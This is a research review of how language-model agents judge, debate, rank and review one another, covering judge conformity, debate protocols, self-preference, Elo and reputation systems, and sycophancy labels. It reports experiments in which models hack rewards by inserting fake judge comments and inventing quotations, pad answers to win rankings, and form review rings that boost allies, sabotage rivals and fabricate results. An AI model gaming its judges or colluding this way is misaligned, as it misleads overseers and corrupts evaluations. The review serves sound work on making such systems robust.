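When several language models judged together, they conformed. In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges that had to reach a consensus, a judge in the minority changed its verdict 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority. Forcing a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority abandoned right verdicts 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they abandoned right verdicts 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time, and discussion made the panels more accurate. A developer who adds judges to guard against a bad verdict would therefore do better to use different models, or to count the judges' votes without letting them talk.

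In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one agent proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher than under consultancy, which has no critic. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, and most of the gain came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions it would otherwise have accepted. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

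In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges checked much less themselves once a critic had spoken. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the previous section's argument that an objection is informative only if the objector was free to agree. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from one independent critique.

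### Training agents to win

In all these experiments, the researchers simply told existing models to debate. Irving and colleagues had proposed training models on the judge's verdicts, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model learned to solve hard maths problems and criticise solutions. A weaker model, fixed during training, judged each solution eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

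Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as it learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or the critic into its solutions. When training was 30% complete, it did this in about 90% of cases. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A solver trained on the answer key itself reached 77.3%. The two-point gain from adding a critic is modest. The stability is more useful, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

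However, the critic did not become honest. Its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received a higher reward when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely confirmed any. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work. Letting the solver reply offset much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues expect that debate training will usually teach agents to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

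### Errors that neither side can find

In the prime-number debate, Bob could always point to the part of Alice's claim that was wrong. But Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), ran debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with an error that neither side could locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that such a number has factors without finding them. Suppose a dishonest debater denies that it has any, claiming first that there is no factor below some number *X*, and second that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a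 judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than running the test. They could not find a similar clue in the physics arguments.

A debater can build such an argument without knowing where its error is. The debater picks a subclaim that should be true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process for the subclaim. After many repetitions, the argument will probably rest on several plausible falsehoods. The judge can't check every step, and if an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks ten at random will miss the flaw 99% of the time and the argument will look sound. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater could also say about a sound argument.

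*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says debate needs a solution to this problem before developers could rely on it to train honest systems. It also calls for good human input and for guarantees that training explores enough of the possible strategies.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is too high or too low.

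Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten subclaims that must all be true, but one is false and neither agent knows which. Bob says exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true, so his estimates imply that the conclusion is unsupported. Alice now picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low. In a simplified one-round version, she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Obscuring the error no longer helps her, because she can't find it either.

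An honest prover can provably win against any estimator, and an estimator can provably keep a dishonest prover from winning on average. The honest prover's guarantee assumes that she can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly and that the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, where a larger ρ means a more fragile argument.

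Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, where two-thirds of the studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error at each step can be enough to guarantee a mistake somewhere. An honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With two levels, the guaranteed reward is 1/64 when ρ is 4 but one millionth when ρ is 100, which is a very weak training signal.

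If the only arguments for a true answer are unstable, the protocol may reject it. Rejecting a true answer is safer than accepting a false one, but it limits what debate can establish. Bob's work also grows quickly with the number of subclaims at each level, by a factor of about 500 for three subclaims and a billion for ten. The July 2026 version of the theorem corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

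There is little evidence yet on how the protocol works in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the two roles and report that the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or stopped exchanging useful information. But the model they used had only one billion parameters and may have been too weak to play either role well.

### Does the judge reward truth or persuasion?

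*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were more persuasive than world-championship debaters and professional canvassers. In one experiment, they were more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations to charity. Their advantage seems to come from supplying more information, faster. Coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and keep its messages to human length. This is a reason to limit the length of arguments in debates with human judges too.

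Both sides in a judged debate are usually copies of the same model, so their persuasive skill should cancel out unless one answer is easier to defend. The evidence that the true answer is easier to defend is mixed. Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when assigned the right answer, and that this advantage grew with their skill. The right answer also had an advantage in the 2024 study of nine sets of questions, but that advantage did not clearly grow with skill. In the 2026 training study, a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict improved only slowly, even though the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions.

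*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for what they already believe, which favours the truth when those beliefs are right. But in side-by-side comparisons, their arguments against their own beliefs scored higher for clarity and relevance, so a judge who rewards good writing could favour the wrong side. Changing the judge's personality is unlikely to fix this, since Yao and colleagues found that a judge's agreeableness made little difference to accuracy.

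The judge's own knowledge seems to matter more. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for true or false claims in conversations with people. When people were unsure of the answer, the models persuaded them equally well of truths and falsehoods. Falsehoods were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. But confidence was a poor guide to who knew the truth, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. These people heard only one side, and an opponent might have exposed some of the falsehoods. But an unsure judge with nothing to check would still have to choose between two persuasive accounts.

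## How can agents rank one another, and can the ranking be gamed?

Agents can rank a whole set of answers, compare answers two at a time, or give more weight to the votes of agents that others rate highly. The resulting rankings agree roughly with answer keys, and less consistently with human experts, but agents can game them. Models favour their own answers even when the answers are anonymous. Agents in an alliance readily raise their allies' ratings and lower everyone else's. Assigning reviewers at random limits the damage, and ratings based on outcomes that agents can check are harder to fake than ratings based on opinion.

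### Ranking anonymous answers

In 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released LLM Council, a small program that sends a user's question to several companies' models. The program then asks the models "to review and rank each other's work", according to his description, quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council*. Each model sees the other models' answers without names and judges them for accuracy and insight, according to VentureBeat. A "chairman" model then reads the question, the answers and the rankings, and writes the reply the user sees.

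Models favour their own answers even when names are hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers, including its own, without names. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that same answer. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The table shows five of them.

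| Model | Average rank from all eight judges | Places by which it favoured its own answers | Comparisons in which it preferred its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answer first, but the other judges usually ranked that answer first too. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other seven judges gave them about 4.7. Leaving out self-votes would drop Sol below Claude Sonnet 5, whose answers the other judges ranked at about 4.5.

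The study can't show which judges were right because doctors had not finished checking the answers. But the models can't all have ranked their own answers correctly, because the ranks they gave themselves average 3.4, while the true ranks of eight answers must average 4.5.

When the researchers showed the names on 200 of the questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so the models probably respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning rather than to the name. Doubling an answer's length was also associated with a rise of 1.3 places, which an agent could exploit by padding its work.

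The simplest remedy is to ignore self-votes. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) discards the rank each model gives itself, then looks for the overall order that contradicts the fewest of the remaining preferences. Some bias may remain, because models may also favour answers by other models from the same company. Ansari and colleagues could not separate that tendency from self-preference.

*PRD* (Li, Patel and Du, 2023) compared peer rankings with human opinion. Five models answered 80 open-ended questions, and models judged the answers in pairs without being told which model wrote each one. GPT-4, the best single judge, agreed with the human majority on 64.3% of the pairs, and a weighted vote of all the judges agreed on 67.3%. GPT-4 also rated its own answers higher than people did, and ranked GPT-3.5 above the open model Vicuna, although people preferred Vicuna. The full panel ranked all five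 models in the same order as people did, even when every judge had an equal vote.

Li, Patel and Du also let judges discuss their verdicts. On comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, where judges could declare a tie, GPT-4 alone matched the human verdict 35.0% of the time. A discussion between GPT-4 and Claude raised this to 36.8%, while a vote of the whole panel raised it to 43.8%. As in the debates described earlier, pooling separate judgements helped more than discussion.

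### Contests and Elo ratings

A judge can read eight answers at once, but not hundreds of research ideas. A program can instead hold contests between two ideas at a time and turn the results into ratings. The usual method is the Elo system, which comes from chess. If an idea rated *R* meets one rated *R*ₒ, its expected score is

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*ₒ − *R*)/400))

and its new rating is *R* + *K*(*S* − *E*). Here *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how far one result can move a rating.

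Suppose an idea rated 1300 meets one rated 1200, with *K* = 32. The favourite's expected score is 0.64. If it loses, it drops by 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, and its opponent gains the same amount. If the favourite wins, it gains about 12 points, because that result was less surprising.

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes how Google's AI Co-Scientist uses such a tournament to rank research hypotheses. A scientist states a goal, and agents built on Gemini 2.0 write hypotheses and criticise them. Each hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200. When two highly rated hypotheses meet, a ranking agent simulates a scientific debate of several turns before picking a winner. It compares lower-rated hypotheses in a single step. Another agent summarises why hypotheses win or lose and adds the summary to the other agents' instructions. Revised hypotheses enter as new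 contestants, so a bad revision can't replace a good original.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with an answer key, answers with higher ratings were more often right, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. Gottweis and colleagues compared the accuracy of the rated answers with the average accuracy of single Gemini answers, but not with the accuracy of a majority vote, so it isn't clear that the tournament was worth the extra computation.

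The evidence on real research ideas is weaker. For 11 research goals, experts ranked the Co-Scientist's output against that of three ordinary models, from 1 (best) to 4. The Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give 2.5. Some drugs it suggested for leukaemia inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory, but cancer specialists had chosen which suggestions to test, so this result does not test the tournament's ranking.

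Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose as the system ran. This doesn't prove the hypotheses improved, because the agents were receiving summaries of what the ranking agent rated highly. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that hypotheses may earn high ratings for qualities that don't match accuracy or scientists' preferences.

Elo ratings also depend on the order of the contests, a weakness that *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) points out. Suppose ideas A and B both start at 1200 and each beats the other once. If A wins first, the ratings become 1216 and 1184. B then gains 17.5 points because its win is slightly unexpected, and finishes ahead by 1201.5 to 1198.5. If B had won first, A would have finished ahead. A designer can avoid this by fitting a strength for every idea to all the results at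 once, as the Bradley–Terry model does. In that model, A beats B with probability *s*_A/(*s*_A + *s*_B), where *s* is an idea's strength.

The other weakness is that a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no ranking can respect all three preferences. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff et al., 2025) found such cycles in 5 to 15% of cases among five small models. One of these models, GPT-4.1 Nano, also picked the first answer in both orders 42% of the time. When judges had to comment on each answer separately before choosing, cycles fell to 3 to 6% and Nano's preference for the first answer fell to 24%. *EigenBench* also ran every comparison in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties.

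### Do the rankings agree with experts?

New research ideas have no known correct scores, so researchers compare model judges with human experts, and the level of agreement varies widely. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared model scores with 25,139 expert ratings of hypotheses. No model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the experts' on any criterion. Two of the model judges also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own, which the expert ratings did not support.

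Stronger models seem to be better judges. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated at 0.59 with the experts', compared with 0.43 for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. The experts' scores correlated with one another at only 0.57. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked 50 people with advanced training to choose between pairs of AI-written research reports. The model judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

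Experts barely agree with one another, so matching their level of agreement is a low standard for a model. In *InsightPro*, experts and models both agreed least on soundness, the criterion closest to whether an idea is correct. Soundness was also the only criterion on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another. So a high rank for a new idea is better evidence that experts would find it interesting than that it is true.

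Experts and models agree more when they rank whole systems than when they rank single ideas, because errors about single ideas partly cancel out. *Before the Action* (2026) ranked systems that generate hypotheses, using 1,500 comparisons judged by both experts and a model. The experts' ranking and the model's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.90. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In biomedicine, tau was only 0.53.

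### Letting trusted agents count for more

If some agents are better judges than others, their votes should count for more, but the group first has to find out which agents those are. Recursive weighting uses the votes themselves to do this. An endorsement counts for more if it comes from an agent that other well-endorsed agents endorse. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes two well-known examples, PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links to them, and EigenTrust, which rates the members of a peer-to-peer network. In the simplest version, agent *j*'s weight is

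*t*ⱼ = Σᵢ *t*ᵢ*T*ᵢⱼ

where *T*ᵢⱼ is the share of agent *i*'s endorsement that goes to agent *j*, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose that, among three agents, A endorses B, B splits its vote equally between A and C, and C endorses A. B's weight must equal A's, since A gives B its whole vote and nobody else endorses B. C's weight must be half of B's. If the weights sum to 1, they are 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. A's 0.4 is the sum of 0.2 from B and 0.2 from C.

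Now suppose B drops C and endorses only A. C's weight falls to zero, however good its work is, so its vote stops counting. A and B each have a weight of 0.5, even if they have done nothing except endorse each other.

A common safeguard is to set aside part of the weight and distribute it regardless of the votes. If the program sets aside 15% and divides it equally, C keeps a weight of 0.05. EigenTrust gives this share only to agents that the designers already trust. If C is the trusted agent, its weight becomes 0.15, and C decides whether any of that reaches A and B. If C withdraws its endorsement of A, their weight falls toward zero. EigenKarma, a prototype voting system for online forums, instead computes a separate ranking for each user, starting from the people whose posts that user has upvoted. A million votes from strangers make no difference, but a newcomer whom nobody trusts stays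 invisible.

Chang and colleagues tested recursive weighting against an answer key. Fifteen models answered 448 graduate-level science questions and then judged which of two answers was right, without seeing the key. The resulting ranking correlated with the models' true accuracy (tau = 0.77). It separated weak models from strong ones but was less reliable near the top, where it placed the third most accurate model eighth and the fourth most accurate first.

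The recursion probably contributed little to this result. The most trusted judge's vote counted only about 1.6 times as much as the least trusted judge's, so equal votes would probably have given a similar ranking. Li, Patel and Du's method weights judges much less equally, rescaling the weights after each round so that the lowest-scoring judge has none. GPT-4 and Claude ended up with 86.5% of the total weight. On the comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, this weighting raised agreement with people from 43.8% to 46.3%, or two of the 80 questions.

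Both methods assume that agents that do a task well also judge it well. Chang and colleagues think this is probably true of kindness but may not be true of plain speaking. The assumption is plausible for factual questions unless the models share errors. In that case, models would rate a peer higher for making the same mistake they do, which would give its vote more weight against a model that was right.

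### Review rings and sabotage

Agents can also collude to raise their ratings. Chang and colleagues told some agents to slip the word "plebeian" into their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. As they added up to five of these conspirators to a group of three honest agents, the conspirators' ratings rose quickly, while the honest agents' ratings relative to one another hardly changed. The conspirators didn't always follow their instructions, and Chang and colleagues expect that with a more forceful prompt, the conspirators would dominate once they were a majority.

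Those agents cheated because their prompt told them to. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead let agents choose whether to write an honest paper, fabricate a result or submit nothing. It simulated a conference over ten rounds with 50 agents, each both an author and a reviewer, so agents reviewed papers that competed with their own. Every paper got four reviewers, and the conference accepted the top 27%.

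Reviewers knew the honest score for each paper. They could report it or sabotage a rival by giving a score two levels lower. Ten of the agents belonged to two rings of five, and ring members could also give an ally's paper the top score. Every dishonest score carried a 1% chance of an audit, and an agent caught by an audit could not submit papers for two rounds.

The researchers ran 90 such conferences with two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.7-Flash. Under the "fixed" rule, every agent could submit three papers per round. Under the "score" rule, agents with higher past scores could submit more. The table shows how often agents took each dishonest option when all the dishonest options were available, and the percentage of papers with fabricated results.

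| Model and rule | Sabotage by agents outside rings | Sabotage by ring members | Boosting of allies | Fabricated papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, fixed | 11.8 | 75.2 | 94.1 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek, score | 19.7 | 79.5 | 95.4 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek, fixed, own papers only | 11.6 | 39.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 |
| Qwen, fixed | 13.2 | 30.0 | 96.4 | 56.1 |
| Qwen, score | 11.2 | 32.4 | 97.9 | 51.3 |
| Qwen, fixed, own papers only | 14.5 | 26.3 | 95.5 | 55.2 |

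Ring members almost always boosted their allies, and they sabotaged outsiders much more often than other agents did. DeepSeek agents hardly ever fabricated results, while Qwen agents did so in more than half of their papers.

Some of the extra sabotage was rational. Knocking out an accepted paper frees one place, but the saboteur can't choose which paper gets it. If 50 rejected papers are equally likely to get the place, an agent with one of them gains a 2% chance of acceptance. A ring of five agents with one rejected paper each gains a 10% chance that one of their papers is accepted, at the same risk of an audit.

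To remove this motive, the researchers told ring members to count only their own papers (the rows marked "own papers only"). The gap between members and outsiders shrank, but 44% of it remained for DeepSeek and 71% for Qwen. In a simulation without language models, agents that calculated their best move under the same goal showed no gap. Simply telling these models that they belonged to an alliance seems to have made them more hostile to outsiders. This resembles the "Group Blue" experiment described earlier, in which a meaningless label changed how readily models gave in to their peers.

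These rates don't show how often agents would cheat in ordinary use, because the prompt listed the dishonest options, stated the payoffs and assigned the alliances. But when DeepSeek agents could choose their own allies, they accepted about a fifth of the proposals they received and kept 69 to 93% of their pacts.

In the DeepSeek conferences with sabotage, the total value of accepted papers was 8% higher than in honest conferences under the fixed rule and 15% higher under the score rule. One likely reason is that authors held back fewer papers when sabotage was possible, so the conference accepted more. In the simulation of calculating agents, by contrast, sabotage lowered the total value by 1.5% under the fixed rule and 13.5% under the score rule. It also made scores a worse guide to quality. Collusion mainly changed whose papers were accepted.

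### What makes a ranking harder to game?

Audits helped little in these experiments. A 1% chance of an audit did not deter ring members. In a simulation where calculating agents could form unlimited alliances, pairs that repeatedly boosted each other had a 30% chance of detection. The value of accepted papers still fell by 35%, compared with 40% without detection.

Random assignment of reviewers was much more effective. Suppose 20 reviewers in a pool of 10,000 form a ring, and each paper gets four reviewers. The chance that a ring member's paper goes to one of the other 19 is about 4 × 19/9,999, or 0.76%. An ally's boost changes the decision about 31% of the time, so collusion changes the decision on about 0.24% of the ring's papers. If reviewers can ask for particular papers and the conference grants 30% of allies' requests, the chance that at least one ally gets the paper is 1 − 0.7¹⁹,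 or 99.9%. Collusion then changes the decision on 71% of the ring's papers, and making the pool larger doesn't help. Any system in which agents choose what to review or upvote has this weakness.

Dropping the highest and lowest score for each paper is an easy extra measure. In pools of 50, it removed 31% of a ring's advantage.

Designers can also make support harder to fake. *Internet 3.0* (2025) simulated a directory that ranks agents by how often other agents call on them. A clique of five to ten mediocre agents rose in the ranking by calling one another, but gained much less when the directory also took measured competence into account. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates sellers in an agent marketplace by tracing payments through the buyers and sellers that a given buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks, these ratings were about 23 times harder to manipulate than ratings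 based on similarities between buyers' histories. However, a seller can have paying customers even if its work is incorrect.

In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose a system that grades the evidence behind each rating, with an expert's review counting for more than an automatic check. The system keeps a separate record for each type of work, so an agent with 500 successful debugging tasks would not automatically get a security audit ahead of one with 30 expert-checked audits. Agents would also put up a deposit, which they could lose for bad work. Chishti and colleagues have not tested the system.

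A further problem is how to treat an agent with few ratings. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built a service called Cairn in which agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have used. Each starts with one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad one. The program takes the average, μ, then pulls it towards 0.5 when there is little evidence:

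score = *c*μ + (1 − *c*)/2, with *c* = *n*/(*n* + 3)

where *n* is the number of real ratings. One real rating of zero gives μ = 1/3 and *c* = 1/4, so the score falls only from 0.5 to 0.458. After ten ratings of zero, it would be about 0.18. Old ratings lose half their weight every three days, so an agent can't live for long on past success.

This protects an agent from a single malicious rating, but it lets an agent with a bad record return under a new name and start again at 0.5. Some older systems prevent this by starting newcomers at the lowest possible score, which makes it harder for honest newcomers to attract work.

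In simulations with liars, slanderers and colluding cliques, Cairn's scores matched agents' true success rates closely as long as most raters were honest, but detection collapsed when dishonest raters approached half of the total. Detection also depended on how agents used the scores. It was almost perfect when agents chose partners at random or merely favoured those with high scores, but it almost stopped working when they refused to deal with anyone below 0.5, because low-rated agents got no more work and so no new ratings.

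The honest raters in these simulations could also see whether each request had succeeded, but reviewers of a new research result have no such check. Without one, a rating is only an opinion, and designers need another way to encourage honest reports. One option is peer prediction, which scores each agent's report by comparing it with other agents' reports.

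## Does it help to tell agents which of their peers are sycophantic?

Telling agents which of their peers tend to give in to users made the group about ten percentage points more accurate in the only experiment on the question. But the user was wrong every time, so the agents could have gained as much by opposing users more often. No one appears to have tested whether this helps when users are sometimes right.

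### The experiment

Kasprova and colleagues had six open models discuss multiple-choice exam questions: Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. A user picks a wrong answer and asks whether it is correct. Each agent first replies alone with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". Over five rounds, the agents then see their peers' verdicts and may change their own. The final majority verdict is the group's answer. The agents never see one another's reasoning, so they can weigh only how many peers take each side and who those peers are.

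The ranking tells them something about who the peers are. It gives each peer one of four labels, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic".

The labels come from scores on a separate set of 250 questions. The stance-change score, explained in the first section, compares a model's neutral answers with its verdicts on the user's answers. If the neutral answer differs from the user's on 200 questions and the model sides with the user on 60 of those, its score is 60/200, or 0.30. The other 50 questions don't count because the model had already chosen the user's answer.

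A cruder measure, the agreement rate, is the share of all 250 questions on which the model agrees with the user. If the model also agrees on 45 of the remaining 50, its agreement rate is 105/250, or 0.42. A third measure uses the same 200 questions as the stance-change score but averages the probability the model gives to the word "correct". A model that gives "correct" a probability of 0.4 will usually answer "incorrect", so the stance-change score would not show how close it came to agreeing with the user.

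Kasprova and colleagues calculate the scores in three ways:

- The solo score comes from the model's verdicts when it works alone.
- The discussion score comes from its final verdicts in a pilot discussion with the other five models.
- The dynamic score starts at the solo score and rises by 0.2 whenever a model that disagreed with the user when asked neutrally switches to the user's side. A model that starts at 0.30 and switches to the user's side twice reaches 0.70. Its label can change from one round to the next.

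The solo score, the simplest scoring method, worked best. It raised the accuracy of the majority verdict by 10.5 percentage points over a discussion without labels. Llama 3B gained the most of any model, 22 points, while Qwen 7B showed no statistically significant gain under any scoring method. The agents' accuracy fell as they talked without labels, but rose and then levelled off when they had them.

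The researchers used each of the 250 test questions three times, once for each measure, and counted 750 cases. If their significance tests treat these cases as independent, the results are less certain than they look. However, there was also a gain of 14 points when they reused the earlier solo scores on 15 new subjects, including astronomy and philosophy, with 15 questions each. A developer could therefore score a set of models once and use the ranking on other topics.

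### Did influence move to the better models?

Kasprova and colleagues say the labels work by shifting influence from the small Llama models to larger, more reliable ones. They credit a peer with influence whenever an agent switches to the verdict that the peer held in the round before. The table averages their figures to give each model's percentage share of the credit. If all peers were equally influential, each would have 20%.

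| Model | No labels | Labels from solo scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 25.6 | 22.6 |
| Llama 8B | 20.4 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3B | 17.6 | 21.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 18.4 | 21.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 17.6 | 19.0 |
| Qwen 32B | 19.6 | 20.0 |

Influence moved from Llama to Qwen, but mostly to the two smallest Qwen models. Qwen 32B, which almost never agreed with a wrong user when alone, gained hardly any. Qwen 14B agreed with wrong users more often than any of the other five models when alone, yet its share of influence also rose. Llama 3B remained the most influential model.

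The measure is also crude because there are only two possible verdicts. An agent that switches to "incorrect" after four peers have said so is counted as following all four, even if only one influenced it. The gain in accuracy is therefore better established than the explanation for it.

### The user is always wrong

The user's answer was always false, so "incorrect" was always the right verdict. An agent that said "incorrect" without reading the question would have scored 100%, and anything that made agents oppose the user would have raised their accuracy.

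It also means that the agreement rate is the same as the error rate. A model that agrees with the user 42% of the time is right 58% of the time. Kasprova and colleagues report in their conference poster that Llama 3B's sycophancy after the discussion fell by 21.6 points, nearly the same as its 22-point gain in accuracy. These are largely the same change counted twice, so the fall in sycophancy is not separate evidence that the labels work.

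The prompt's wording may have encouraged agents to oppose the user. It describes a more sycophantic agent as "more likely in past cases to validate the user's incorrect stance". This implies that earlier users were wrong, and agents may infer that the current user is too.

To check whether the scores mattered, Kasprova and colleagues also ran discussions with randomly assigned labels. Random labels worked less well than real ones, so it matters which agent gets which label. But they still generally reduced sycophancy somewhat, which suggests that part of the benefit came from the prompt's wording or from having labels at all.

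Comparing the real labels with random ones can't show that the real ones lead agents towards the truth. Suppose Qwen 32B answers "incorrect" and Llama 3B answers "correct". The real ranking favours Qwen 32B, while a random one is as likely to favour either. The real ranking would have the same advantage over random ones in this experiment even if Qwen 32B rejected everything users said, true or false.

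The sycophancy scores also outperformed another control, which ranked the agents by accuracy. In an ordinary test, the most accurate peers should be the best guides, but here a model's readiness to oppose users may have predicted its verdicts better than its knowledge did. The experiment also seems to have presented the accuracy ranking to the agents as sycophancy labels, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if agents knew which peers were accurate.

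Kasprova and colleagues say an advantage of their scores is that they need no answer key, but the scores do require a user answer known to be false. If users' answers were unchecked, a model that corrected a mistake because the user was right would look as sycophantic as one that gave up a correct answer. The advantage is still useful because it is often easier to know that one answer is wrong than to know which is right. For example, a developer could insert an error into a program and ask models whether the program works.

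### The missing experiment

A better test would include users who are right. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) does this for single models by asking for the greatest common divisor of two numbers in three versions, where the user suggests no answer, the right answer or a wrong one. The six agents could likewise discuss each question once with a user who is right and once with a user who is wrong. Some groups would get no labels, some real labels and some random ones. Others would get only a warning that users are sometimes wrong, to measure the effect of that hint.

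The results should give agreement with right users and with wrong users separately. Suppose the labels cut agreement with wrong users by 10.5 points and agreement with right users by *d* points. If a share *p* of users are right, accuracy changes by

(1 − *p*) × 10.5 − *p* × *d*

The labels help as long as *d* is below 10.5 when half the users are right, below 4.5 when 70% are right, and below about 1.2 when 90% are right. Labels that look very good when users are wrong could therefore do harm in ordinary use, where many users are right.

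Studies of single models suggest that *d* could be substantial. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models adopt an answer that conflicts with their own. In half the cases, the model had been wrong and the suggested answer was right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, the rate rose to only 27% for Opus 5, but to 98% for Sonnet 5. A sycophancy ranking would favour Opus 5, although Opus 5 was also much less likely to accept good corrections.

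Prompts that warned the models against sycophancy had a similar side effect. They made the models less likely to follow users, but also less likely to follow trustworthy sources, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87 for the four strongest models). *Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites a related finding that steering a model away from sycophancy, by adjusting its internal activity as it runs, also made it agree less with users who were right.

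*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) shows how testing a model only with users who are wrong can be misleading. In the paper's test, the user argues for each side of a question in turn. On whether cats or dogs are better, the model agreed with one side 100% of the time and the other 95%. On the shape of the Earth, it always agreed with one side and never with the other. On knuckle-cracking, it never agreed with one side, presumably the myth that it causes arthritis, but agreed with the other only 45% of the time. A test with only wrong users would give the model a perfect score on knuckle-cracking, even though it failed to agree with users who were right more than half the time.

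A fairer ranking would reward models for telling right users from wrong ones. Suppose model A agrees with 95% of right users and 30% of wrong ones, while model B agrees with 40% and 5%. B would rank higher under Kasprova and colleagues' scores, because it agrees with wrong users less often. But if half the users are right, A gives the right verdict 82.5% of the time and B only 67.5%. Ranking models by the difference between their two agreement rates, 65 points for A and 35 for B, would put A first.

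### Do agents follow labels too readily?

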